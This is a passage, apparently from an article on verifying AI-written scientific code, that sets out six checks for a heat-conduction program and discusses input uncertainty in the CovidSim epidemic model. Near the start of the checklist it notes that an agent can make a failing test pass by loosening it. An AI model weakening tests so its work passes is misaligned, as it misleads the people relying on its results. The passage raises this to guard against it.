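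Gavin Schmidt says models that combine physics with learned components are still mostly experimental, partly because the learned components become unstable or give nonsense more often than conventional ones. He is much more enthusiastic about agents that translate existing climate codes. The translated code also fits Schneider's standard better than a number from a chatbot, because people can inspect the program and test each part.

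### Six checks for a program

The same agent can write most of the following checks, but a person should set the pass marks beforehand, since an agent can also make a failing test pass by loosening it. The example is a program that computes the temperature $u$ in a bar with heating $q(x)$ and conductivity $k(x)$. In the steady state,

$$-(k\,u')' = q.$$

**1. Units and limiting cases.** A steel bar 100 millimetres long responds to heating over a time of about $L^2/\alpha$, or 14 minutes. If the program reads the length as 100 metres, this time becomes 26 years and the simulated bar hardly warms. A limiting case can reveal errors that a unit check cannot, such as a wrong factor of two. With constant conductivity, uniform heating and both ends at zero, the peak temperature must be $qL^2/(8k)$. This test would not reveal mistakes in how the program handles varying conductivity.

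**2. Conservation.** The change in stored heat must equal the heat generated minus the heat that leaves through the ends. A mismatch can reveal a missing heat source or a faulty boundary condition. However, a program that uses twice the correct conductivity can still conserve energy perfectly. The unstable scheme described earlier can too, because any heat that leaves one cell enters its neighbour.

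**3. A manufactured solution.** The tester chooses a solution and works out the heating that would produce it. For a bar of length 1 with $k = 1 + x$ and $u = \sin(\pi x)$, the equation gives

$$q = \pi^2(1+x)\sin(\pi x) - \pi\cos(\pi x).$$

The program should then return $\sin(\pi x)$. If the agent wrote $-k\,u'' = q$ by mistake, the largest error would settle at about 0.07 as the grid got finer. The limiting case would have missed this mistake, since the two equations are the same when $k$ is constant. Because $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero at both ends, this test would not expose a program that ignores the end temperatures, so a second test should use nonzero values there. Passing also does not show that the equation suits the real bar. If the agent derives $q$ from its own wrong equation, the program will pass despite the mistake.

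**4. Grid refinement.** The tester repeats the manufactured problem with the spacing halved each time. Suppose the errors are 4.0e-3, 1.0e-3 and 2.5e-4. Each is a quarter of the previous one, so the observed order is

$$\log_2\frac{4.0\times10^{-3}}{1.0\times10^{-3}} = \log_2\frac{1.0\times10^{-3}}{2.5\times10^{-4}} = 2.$$

If the method should be second-order, this is a good sign, and four more halvings should bring the error just below 1e-6. Errors that only halve each time would suggest a mistake, often at a boundary. In a simulation over time, the time step has to shrink too, or the error from it will eventually hide the improvement. A program can converge at the right order and still solve the wrong equation. Refinement stops helping once rounding error dominates. In Coveney and Succi's example, the slope of $x^4$ computed from two nearby points gets more accurate only until the spacing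 reaches about 1e-3 in single precision and 1e-6 in double.

**5. A higher-precision rerun.** Rerunning the code on the same grid, with only the number format changed, shows how much rounding affects the result. The tester should confirm the format of the stored numbers, because the machine-learning libraries JAX and PyTorch use single precision by default. The rerun can miss a constant that was already inaccurate, like the Patriot's stored value of 0.1. It also leaves the solver's tolerance unchanged, so the tester should tighten that separately.

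**6. An independent solver.** An established program should solve the real problem from inputs that someone else has prepared. This can catch a wrong equation that passed every earlier test. The two answers for the quantity that matters to the decision should differ by no more than their combined estimated errors. A second language model is a poor substitute because it may make the same mistake. In one TheoPhysEval problem, three different models working without web search all computed lengths where the question required areas. The established program may be the one that is wrong when the two disagree, as the experts' corrected solutions showed, and both programs may share a wrong material property or physical assumption even when they agree.

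A program can pass all six checks and still give a misleading answer if its inputs are uncertain. Highfield gives the example of CovidSim, the epidemic model that helped shape the British government's response to COVID-19 in 2020. Coveney's team ran it thousands of times with plausible values for its uncertain inputs. In one scenario, the average death toll was almost double that of the single run in an influential report. Three inputs accounted for between half and two thirds of the variation: the delay before an infected person becomes infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before a suspected case isolates.
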